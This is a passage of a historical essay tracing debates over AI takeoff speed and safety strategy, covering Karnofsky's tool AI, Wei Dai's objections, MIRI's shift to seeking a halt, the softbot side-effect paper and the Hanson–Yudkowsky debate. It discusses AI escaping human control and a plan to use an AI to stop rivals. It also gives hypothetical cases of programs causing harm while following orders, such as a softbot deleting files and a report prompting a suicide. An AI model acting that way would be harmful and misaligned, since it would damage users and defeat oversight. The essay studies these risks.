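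Goertzel therefore wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment. Humanity could then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. Any such proof would rest on today's physics and on an exact definition of "safe", and he suspected that a mind with realistic computing power must be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

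Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed mainly about how capable an AI must be before a hard takeoff can begin. Yudkowsky believed that a sense for code could set one off early, so even an AI with a toddler's abilities could be dangerous. Goertzel put the threshold above human level, which would let people learn a lot before they reached it. Researchers have since spent years experimenting on AIs that hold conversations and write programs, and none has started a hard takeoff, which supports Goertzel's plan to study early systems.

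His plan for what should come next was weaker. It relied on humanity to consider a pause, yet he wrote in the same essay that the human race "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress".

Another LessWrong essay, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, made the dependence on speed explicit. It argued that even a plan with little chance of success could be the right one if a hard takeoff were certain to follow soon after the first AGI, but that nobody knew whether it would. The essay also pointed out a conflict within the strategy, because a team careful enough to insist on a proof will probably lose a race against teams that don't.

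### A bet on an untested theory

Holden Karnofsky, a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the plan would be dangerous even if the institute built the AI first. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a vastly powerful AI and had what it believed was an airtight argument that the AI was Friendly, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the AI on.

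He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that the institute would be placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without any experiment to test it. By the institute's own account, a small error could be fatal, whether it was in the AI's goals, the proof, or the way the AI modelled the world. Having only one attempt is a reason to be careful, but it is also a reason not to try. The institute could answer only that someone less careful would otherwise go first.

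Karnofsky proposed an alternative, which he called *tool AI*. A tool works out the best action and reports it, whereas an *agent* also carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that almost all software could run as a tool and that AGI probably could too. People could then use a tool AGI to study how to make a safe agent, and its help might make all earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary.

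Some of the institute's supporters told him that an AI would have to improve itself to become so capable, and that this would make it an agent. He replied that people could let a tool improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. He also expected any program capable of such self-improvement to already be useful as a powerful tool.

Yudkowsky answered that a tool would need much the same safety work. Someone would still have to specify what counts as a good report, and the specification could go wrong. In one reader's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts with great confidence that he will soon die, so he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. People also can't check every plan. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they may have to rely on its description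 of what the protein does.

He added that plenty of software already acts without asking, such as factory robots and stock-trading programs, which would be useless if a person had to approve each step. Later events supported both men. The first general AI systems to reach a mass audience mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky had pictured, but companies soon connected them to web browsers and other programs so they could carry out tasks themselves.

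Karnofsky's remaining objection concerned the takeoff. He thought Friendliness theory mattered only if there was a "discrete jump" to AGI, and he had found no public argument that a jump was likely. If specialised AIs improved steadily instead, they might change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and accepted that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing.

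### Why tests might not help

In October 2013, Yudkowsky explained why he didn't trust experiments to make a superintelligence safe. He and Muehlhauser were discussing MIRI's plans with Karnofsky, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky would rely on statistics when the next case came from the same source as the earlier ones. For example, after a thousand safe draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw from that barrel.

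An AI that has passed ten thousand trials in simulation is in a new situation when it acts in the real world. If it has also become superintelligent by then, it has options it never had during the trials. Yudkowsky doubted that testing could give even 90% confidence in such a system.

Steinhardt replied that a system that blindly did whatever had worked before would be too fragile to work well at all. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are also the result of what worked before, and that they have trouble in new surroundings, such as a world with high-fructose corn syrup.

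The argument partly supports the claim that there is only one attempt, even without a hard takeoff. The first AI able to overpower humanity will be in a situation that no earlier test fully reproduced, even if it took thirty years to get there. But the speed of takeoff still affects how much that situation differs from the tests. People can learn a good deal about the next system by testing the current one if each is only slightly more capable than the last, but very little if an AI goes from human level to far beyond it in a week.

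Yudkowsky also told the group that he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He thought safety had to be part of the design from the beginning, and Muehlhauser compared this to the software in an autopilot. The AI would have to come from a project far more concerned about safety than any Yudkowsky could see, though not necessarily from "MIRI's basement".

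Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did in advance, the later in a project they could apply it. If he was right, MIRI could help other people's projects and did not need one of its own.

### Problems that a small team can't see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about the plan for most of this time. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) says his opposition began in 2004 and quotes his suggestion from that year that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of AI and exploring other routes to the Singularity, such as increasing human intelligence.

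Wei Dai's best-known objection, quoted in Karnofsky's review, came from cryptography. He feared that someone would show a design to be safe and that the proof, or the definition of safety behind it, would then turn out to be wrong. Cryptographers have often proved widely used systems secure, published the proofs for the whole field to attack, and found out years later that an assumption was false. An AI is much more complicated than a cryptographic system, and a small team working in secret gets far less criticism.

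In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Wei Dai applied the same reasoning to philosophy. A Friendly AI would need correct answers to many philosophical questions, including what is good and how to make decisions. Judging by past attempts to answer such questions, he argued, one team would be very unlikely to get them all right.

By 2025 he was calling the dangers that a team fails to notice *illegible safety problems*. He thought they left MIRI with two bad options. A cautious team would realise that it could never be confident enough to launch its AI, so the plan was pointless, while a team that launched anyway would be reckless. This would hold even if making an AI safe turned out to be fairly easy, because the team could not know that it had succeeded.

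Wei Dai made four more objections:

- MIRI was relying on its own new and disputed theories of ethics.
- Success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most people would not have agreed to this if they had known about it.
- The plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments below the essay that nearly all these problems are unavoidable. He argued that an international project run by governments would also have to choose a theory of ethics, and that it would also miss hidden problems and put a few people in a powerful position. If somebody is going to build such an AI anyway, a terrible plan may still be the best one available. Byrnes also doubted that DeepMind's founders were racing against MIRI, because they had probably never expected MIRI to build anything powerful.

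Wei Dai proposed instead to delay AI and use the time to raise a generation of exceptionally intelligent people, for example by selecting embryos. Byrnes replied that existing geniuses have done more to make AI powerful than safe, and that more of them would probably just speed up both kinds of work.

Byrnes was right that a plan needs to be compared with the alternatives, but his defence depends on the claim that nobody can stop everyone else for long. If a long delay is possible, a cautious team has a third option besides Wei Dai's two, which is to wait. People still disagree about this. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes how the physicist Max Tegmark divides the AI safety community into those who want to race to superintelligence safely, because they think it is inevitable, and those who don't want to race at all.

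It had also become hard to establish what MIRI had planned. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to Wei Dai's original description of it as a plan "to take over the world". He wrote that in the decade he had known MIRI's researchers, they had mainly wanted to make technical progress, build a research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Wei Dai changed the wording to "world-altering". He suspected that people at MIRI had held different views and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to take part in building such an AI.

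### From building it to stopping it

MIRI's official documents suggest that its people disagreed. When the institute rewrote its bylaws in early 2013, it committed itself to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. It would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, only "as necessary", build such an intelligence itself. Muehlhauser described this last provision as a compromise with Yudkowsky and hoped that MIRI would never need to use it.

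Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser had changed his mind about the takeoff. Yudkowsky described the mission that October as "just go do it". Muehlhauser gave Open Philanthropy more varied reasons for focusing on mathematics, including that it attracted very able people and that universities took it more seriously than work on strategy. The bylaws made the institute's own role less certain but didn't change the rest of the argument.

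The next change was to the AI itself. Around 2015, Yudkowsky and his colleagues stopped aiming for a first system that would work out humanity's wishes and act on them indefinitely. They wanted a limited one that would do a particular job under human direction. MIRI's strategy update of November 2017 worked backwards from the result:

1. Humanity needs a long, stable period in which to decide what kind of future it wants.
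2. It first has to end the "acute risk period", in which somebody might build an AI that kills everyone.
3. Ending that period will probably take new technology that only AGI can develop in time.
4. A careful project should therefore build a *minimal aligned AGI*, one with the fewest abilities that are enough for the job.

The job might be to run uploaded researchers at high speed, for example, or to stop anyone else from creating a hostile superintelligence. According to Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who took part in the 2025 discussion, people at MIRI also talked about melting all the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her the job had to be much bigger.

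Under this plan, MIRI no longer needed a complete account of human values before the first launch, and people could in principle correct the system afterwards. But one project still had to be far ahead, because a deliberately limited AI can stop every rival only if the rivals are much weaker. Taylor recalls that her colleagues expected such a lead because they expected a very fast takeoff. The plan also left people in charge of an enormously powerful machine. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this would continually tempt them, a problem that a fully independent AI would mostly avoid.

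From 2017, MIRI tried to develop new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and direct, and it kept most of the results private. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this push "has, at this point, largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. The research programme's failure is not evidence about how fast an AI would improve.

In 2023 MIRI turned to politics. MIRI (2024) said its first aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments wouldn't agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. MIRI would continue its research, but policy and communications would probably come first.

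MIRI's two main reasons were that it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. The abilities of OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also made some of its staff think that world-destroying AI might need few or no further advances. Half of the researchers who answered an internal poll in late 2023 expected AGI within about nine years.

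MIRI had given up its claim that nobody can prevent others from building such an AI. It admitted that an agreement would obviously be difficult to enforce, and that until recently it had put much more hope in a solution that used a safe AI. Its new position was close to what Wei Dai suggested in 2004. Yudkowsky and Soares now also thought that people should become more intelligent before trying to solve the technical problem.

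One reader of the announcement thought MIRI was too pessimistic about research. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed their own approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Their failure is therefore fairly weak evidence that nobody can succeed. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also disagreed with the new priorities and wrote in a footnote to the announcement that research was what the institute did best.

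MIRI has continued to expect a fast takeoff through all these changes. *The Problem*, its later introduction to the subject, still argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long near the level of the best human scientists. But the case for a halt depends much less on a fast takeoff than the case for building the first system did. If a smarter-than-human AI would escape human control, a halt would prevent this whether the AI needed a week or twenty years to become that capable. A fast takeoff mainly makes the halt more urgent, because governments would have less time to use an off switch once they saw the danger.

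## Who shared the assumption, who rejected it, and how it spread

The Singularity Institute expected a fast takeoff and designed both its mathematics and its strategy for one. This expectation may have determined the work, or anyone who worried about AI at the time might have arrived at similar problems. Other people thinking about dangerous machines in the same years had very different views about takeoff speed, so comparing their work with the Institute's offers a rough test.

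### Safe software without an explosion

Six years before the institute existed, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, were studying programs that do damage while following orders. *The First Law of Robotics* is named after Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, but it deals with *softbots*, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. In one example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

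They proposed two kinds of limit:

- **Dont-disturb** names a condition that the softbot must never make false. For example, every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape.
- **Restore** names a condition that the softbot may break while it works but should put right by the end, such as compressing again any file it has uncompressed.

The user's orders rank below the first kind and above the second. The softbot is responsible only for the changes it makes, so it doesn't have to hide a private file that everyone could already read. An agent that changes nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb limit, so no set of these limits can contradict itself.

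Before the softbot adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with the list of limits. If deleting a file would break one, it has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow* the harm, if the effect was already true at the start. That fails here because the file still exists.
2. *Confront* it, if the harm happens only under some condition that the softbot can prevent. Deleting a file always removes it, so this fails too.
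3. *Evade* it by making another part of the limit true. The softbot can copy the file to tape first.
4. *Refuse* the action and look for another plan.

Weld and Etzioni also considered making an agent prove that each action was harmless, but they thought this would take far too much computation. Their own method is quick because it does much less, but it requires someone to write the list and the softbot to have complete information about a world that only it changes.

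The paper doesn't mention self-improvement, and its method suits a world without an intelligence explosion. If a softbot destroys something that nobody thought to protect, its user can add it to the list the next day. The institute was preparing for a case in which there might be no chance to correct the mistake. But the underlying problem is the same in both cases, since a machine can do exactly what someone asked and still cause harm.

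### From hardware trends to a sudden transition

Bostrom came much closer to the institute's view, though his first paper on the subject was mainly about computing power. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he estimated that the human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the rate computers were improving, the fastest would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He proposed basing the software on how the brain learns, and guessed that neuroscientists would understand this well enough in about fifteen years.

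A computer passed the lower figure by 2005. Bostrom noted this in a postscript that October, adding that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Powerful enough hardware was clearly not sufficient by itself to produce such a breakthrough. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

His 1998 paper gave several reasons to expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. AIs would help build better AIs, investors would spend more, and one AI could copy another's skills without repeating its training. Even if nobody improved the software, faster processors would make the same AI think faster. This last reason doesn't depend on self-improvement, but it implies a slow takeoff. If processor speed doubles every eighteen months, an AI would take fifteen years to become a thousand times faster.

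Five years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) suggested that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence could be much quicker, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". He reasoned that reaching human level looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. But if reaching human level takes a century of work, a next stage that is ten times easier could still take ten years.

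Bostrom's conclusion about design closely resembled the institute's, and he cited *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote that the first superintelligence might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it, so its designers should make friendliness its top goal. Five years before Omohundro, he argued that a superintelligence would keep such a goal. He limited this argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal, and recommended building a superintelligence that has one. He illustrated the danger with a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

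Bostrom nevertheless wanted superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help humanity survive nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would face its dangers without that help, and then face those of superintelligence too. Suppose each carries a 20% risk of extinction, and superintelligence, if humanity survives it, would remove the risk from nanotechnology. The total risk is then 20% if superintelligence comes first and 36% if it comes second. But if haste raises the risk from superintelligence to 40%, waiting is slightly safer, so Bostrom's two conditions, care and speed, can conflict.

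### Risks that did not depend on AI

Between those two papers, Bostrom (2002) named the wider subject in *Existential Risks*. He defined an *existential risk* as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. He put the total risk of an existential disaster at 25% or more.

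Only a few of his roughly twenty scenarios involve superintelligence, and his main policy proposal, *differential technological development*, doesn't depend on it. The proposal is to try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as developing vaccines before biological weapons. A research programme built on this list of scenarios could drop the assumption of an intelligence explosion and still have plenty to study. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded three years later, studied many of them.

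The institute also studied a route to advanced AI that needs no theory of intelligence. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published the institute's roadmap for *whole brain emulation*, or uploading. Researchers would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, use software to reconstruct its cells and connections from the images, and run the model on a computer. The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum effects, because nobody knew how much a working emulation would need.

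The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends greatly on the level of detail. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in as much detail as the Blue Brain project, which was modelling a small part of the cortex, would take nearly 100,000 times the power of the fastest computer then running.

Emulation can lead to an explosion but doesn't require one. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom described an emulated person who finds ways to become smarter, uses the added intelligence to find more, and far surpasses everyone else. But an emulation that never changed its own design would still run faster on better hardware. So the roadmap was useful whether or not self-improvement led to an explosion, and its technical questions concern microscopes, image analysis and computing power.

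The Foresight Institute expected rapid change from nanotechnology rather than from an intelligence explosion. The nanotechnology Drexler described included machines that could build copies of themselves, so their number could grow very quickly even if no machine ever became more intelligent. In 2000, Foresight published guidelines for developers to keep such machines from reproducing outside a laboratory. Bostrom discussed similar measures in 2002, such as making the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature or stop working after almost any mutation.

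Bostrom presented an early version of that paper at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001 and thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for comments. The three organisations studied overlapping dangers and learned from one another, so their similar views are not independent evidence for a fast takeoff.

### The AI profession's answer

AI researchers considered the question formally in 2008, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), their main professional society, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the association's president, and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired the panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni, a co-author of the softbot paper. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated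 the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex programs, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a way to distinguish its possible forms.

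Most of the other proposals concerned nearer-term problems. The panel discussed how AI could protect people's privacy, how a program could explain its reasoning, and how criminals might attack people with software that learns about its victims. It also considered who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people respond to machines that seem to have feelings.

The interim report doesn't argue against an explosion. It comes closest when it describes AI as a field with "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", whose own scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. This is good evidence that nothing dramatic was about to happen in 2009, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could do the research themselves, because people were doing the research when progress was slow.

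The panel also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, although some members thought more technical work was needed to find out how likely those outcomes were. The opinion of twenty-five leading researchers deserves attention, but readers could not check their reasons.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk given about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that warnings from outside AI had seemed alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to interpret what their cameras recorded. This progress made advanced AI look closer, but it didn't show that AI would improve itself quickly, since people had made the advances.

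### Did the assumption shape the work?

| Who | Pace expected | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Possibly hours or weeks | Goals that survive self-modification |
| Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute | Possibly days, with great uncertainty | Existential risks, goals for a superintelligence, brain emulation |
| Foresight Institute | Rapid change from self-copying machines | Rules for safe nanotechnology |
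| Weld and Etzioni | No assumption | Limits on harmful side effects |
| AAAI panel | An explosion unlikely | Verification, transparency, privacy, security and law |

People who took a fast takeoff seriously worried about having to get a machine's goals right the first time. Those who didn't expect one preferred limits, tests and explanations that people could improve as they gained experience. Both groups worried about machines that obey orders and still do harm, so the assumption influenced which solutions people thought adequate more than whether they saw a problem.

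The comparison covers only a few groups, and they differed in other ways too. Weld, Etzioni and most of the panel built working programs, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly reasoned about programs that didn't exist yet. Someone who works on planners will naturally think about safety in terms of planners, whatever they believe about an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's change of mind is more informative than a comparison between different people. He went from wanting to hurry to urging caution while still expecting a fast takeoff. In 2003, Bostrom accepted that takeoff would be fast and dangerous but still wanted to hurry because of nanotechnology. A fast takeoff makes the first system's goals more important, but it doesn't by itself settle whether to build that system sooner or later.

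### Mailing lists, conferences and money

The idea spread through a few places where the same people kept meeting. In August 1998, a month before the Extropians argued about Vinge's singularity, Bostrom (1998) posted an *FAQ* to their mailing list that defined superintelligence in almost the same words as his paper. In the paper, he thanked Hanson, Sandberg and Hal Finney, who all belonged to the same circle. Ideas that subscribers had discussed with each other could reach an academic journal within months.

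In 2000 Yudkowsky started his own mailing list, SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised to measure how strange a future a person can discuss without alarm. He could expect its readers to take the singularity seriously already, whereas on the Extropians list he had to defend it to people with many other interests. Starting a separate list allowed more detailed discussion of Friendly AI, but it also selected for readers likely to accept Friendly AI's premises.

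Yudkowsky reached more people by writing about reasoning in general. From 2006 he and Hanson wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog supported by the Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2009 his essays became the foundation of LessWrong. Many readers came for advice on thinking clearly and also encountered the case for an intelligence explosion.

The Singularity Summits, which the institute ran every year from 2006 to 2012, brought the subject to a wider public. Speakers at the first, held at Stanford University, included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the singularity's best-known promoter. Sceptics also spoke, such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Another speaker, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, later joined the AAAI panel. Attendees could hear objections, but they also saw that scientists and investors considered the subject worth their time.

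Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, spoke at that first summit and gave the institute more than a million dollars over the years. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, became another major donor after reading Yudkowsky's essays. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, in 2017 Tallinn also funded the grants programme of the new Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and people who had made money from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI. A few wealthy donors could sustain a small field without the approval of a university department or a government agency.

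Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, which freed them from academia's baggage but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. An academic committee might have rejected the whole subject in 2000 because no one could test it, but reviewers might also have demanded a better argument for the speed of takeoff than the keyhole argument.

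The same network helped launch DeepMind. Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel, and in 2008 he completed a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. He and the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 summit, around the time they were founding the company in London with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met Thiel at the summit. His venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Tallinn also invested.

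DeepMind's founders shared the institute's belief that machines could become far more intelligent than people. Through the network, they also picked up the ambition to build such machines and the worry about them, but they didn't adopt the institute's plan for a hand-designed seed AI. Instead, they built programs that learned from experience, starting with video games.

### What the social histories explain

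Several scholars have looked for the sources of these beliefs in the community that held them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies the field as an *epistemic community*, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, and concludes that community-building and research reinforce each other. It describes a hypothetical student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

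This is a good reason to discount agreement within the field, though not to think the shared opinion is wrong. If a hundred researchers learned about takeoff from the same few essays, their agreement is far weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements would be. The study also concentrates on the later field, with its career advisers and large donors, so it offers only indirect evidence about the few dozen people who argued over self-improvement in the 1990s.

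*“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) shows how much those people differed. It covers mainly American writings since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. Taillandier identifies three pictures of the future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They rely on different liberal ideas about what drives history: individuals free to remake themselves, markets that organise scattered knowledge, and the rational adding up of everyone's interests over the long term.

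Different political ideas suggest different answers about the speed and control of an AI takeoff. Someone who trusts markets to organise knowledge will find it natural to expect progress across a whole economy. Someone who thinks in terms of adding up everyone's interests may more easily imagine a single AI that does the adding, as in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. These ideas may have made some takeoff scenarios easier to picture, but they can't show which scenario is correct.

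The most hostile account comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their 2024 paper, which traces the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain common in the movement, and that talk of safety helps its members gather power and avoid accountability. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres adds that these ideologies are a central reason why OpenAI and DeepMind are trying to build AGI. On this account, the hope of utopia preceded the fear that AGI might kill everyone.

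Parts of this fit the early record. The Singularity Institute began by trying to speed up AI. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes a young Yudkowsky who was impatient for the Singularity to end "crack houses, dictatorships, torture chambers, disease, old age". Bostrom's 2002 paper listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, among the things that might hold humanity back. He thought the process was far too slow to matter and noted that IQ scores were rising, but the worry came directly from the eugenics tradition.

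The links to DeepMind are also real, but they explain its founders' interest in AGI better than they explain Google's decision to buy the company in 2014, because a business can want a machine that does any kind of work without having a view about the far future.

In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) later applied the criticism to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, pointing out that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted the singularity for 2021 and soon moved the date to 2025. Like Good's mistaken dates, this counts against Yudkowsky's forecasts more than against his account of takeoff.

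Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the acronym treats separate groups as one. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan accepts that the two share assumptions outsiders may miss, such as that AI will do much to determine the future. But many people accept one of the views the acronym groups together and reject the rest, and someone can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real dispute is over the factual question of whether AI will threaten human survival within thirty years. People's answers determine whether they give priority to AI or worry more about climate change.

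The fear of losing control to machines is also older than any of these movements. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that the danger of machines dominating people would grow as the machines became more capable. His warning, as quoted there, does not require the machines to improve themselves.

An idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true, since a mailing list and a rich donor can spread a sound argument as easily as a bad one. Likewise, the sceptical members of the AAAI panel had an interest in reassuring the public about their profession, but that doesn't make them wrong. Explaining a belief by its social origins is most useful when people ask others to take their word for it, as both Yudkowsky in 1998 and the panel did.

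It also doesn't explain well who disagreed. Much of the most detailed criticism of a hard takeoff came from inside these circles, from More, Hanson, Goertzel and Wei Dai, which would be surprising if membership had been enough to make people believe in one. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky, all prominent on the Extropians list in the 1990s, recently met online to debate the future of AI again.

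## One machine or a whole economy: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Late in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument from ten years earlier in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*. This time they agreed that machines would eventually bring growth far faster than anything on record, but disagreed about where it would happen. Yudkowsky thought it could happen inside one project, while Hanson expected it to spread across an economy of firms and machines that buy from and copy one another. The Singularity Institute's plan to build the first system itself made sense only if Yudkowsky was right.

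### What they disputed

Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else in existence, an event he called "FOOM". He said that most critics objected to the speed, but Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local to one machine.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a scenario he doubts. In this scenario, a single AI system and its small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They then find one big innovation in AI software architecture that lets them quickly find more.

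Hanson listed what he thought they agreed on before the argument began. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky, the list included these points:

- Machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, and its risks were worth considering already.
- It would more likely than not arrive within a century.
- People might get there either by writing the software directly or by emulating human brains.
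- Long-term historical trends say something about the future, but not a great deal.
- Somebody should be working out how to make machine intelligence friendly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. These numbers are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Hanson accepted that even a chance of nearly 1% that one machine will overpower everyone is a reason for some people to study the problem.

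### Hanson's case: growth has been shared

Hanson began with economic history. For long stretches the human economy has doubled at a fairly steady rate, and twice a new way of living has made it double much faster. In round figures, his estimates were:

| Way of living | Began | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
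| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

Farming made growth almost 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. A third change of this size would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson himself estimated a week to a month, and he expected the transition to take a few years at most. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

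Yudkowsky objected to projecting a trend past a change in its causes. Trends can break even without a deep change of that kind, as when house prices rose for years and then fell. Moore's Law, the steady doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, depends on human engineers thinking at human speed. If the engineers thought a million times faster, he argued, nobody should expect chips to improve on the old schedule. He also thought that putting farming and self-improving AI into one category assumed most of what Hanson wanted to prove.

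Hanson replied that people always have to understand new things through concepts they developed for old ones, and that economists had tested their concepts on many cases. He put the chance that the series of speed-ups would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Even that estimate may be too confident, since he counted only about four past transitions, including the arrival of animal brains and of humans. But his case against a local takeoff depends less on the size of the speed-ups than on who benefited from them.

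Hanson thought early humans left the other apes far behind because a useful gene can't pass from one species to another. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because their neighbours could watch, copy and trade with them. Britain grew rich and powerful by industrialising first, but other countries soon had factories too. Hanson concluded that the leader in a new technology stays only a little ahead when information leaks easily, and he thought it had been leaking more easily over time.

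He also listed other conditions that affect the size of a lead. A lead grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when early wins help produce later ones. It shrinks when competitors buy parts from each other or build to common standards. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next improvement, which he said was one of the factors he focused on most.

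### Why Engelbart did not take over the world

Hanson tested the idea of a local takeoff on an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret, use each version to build the next, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

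In his view, Engelbart came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing. He understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, and had a skilled team working on tools to improve tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

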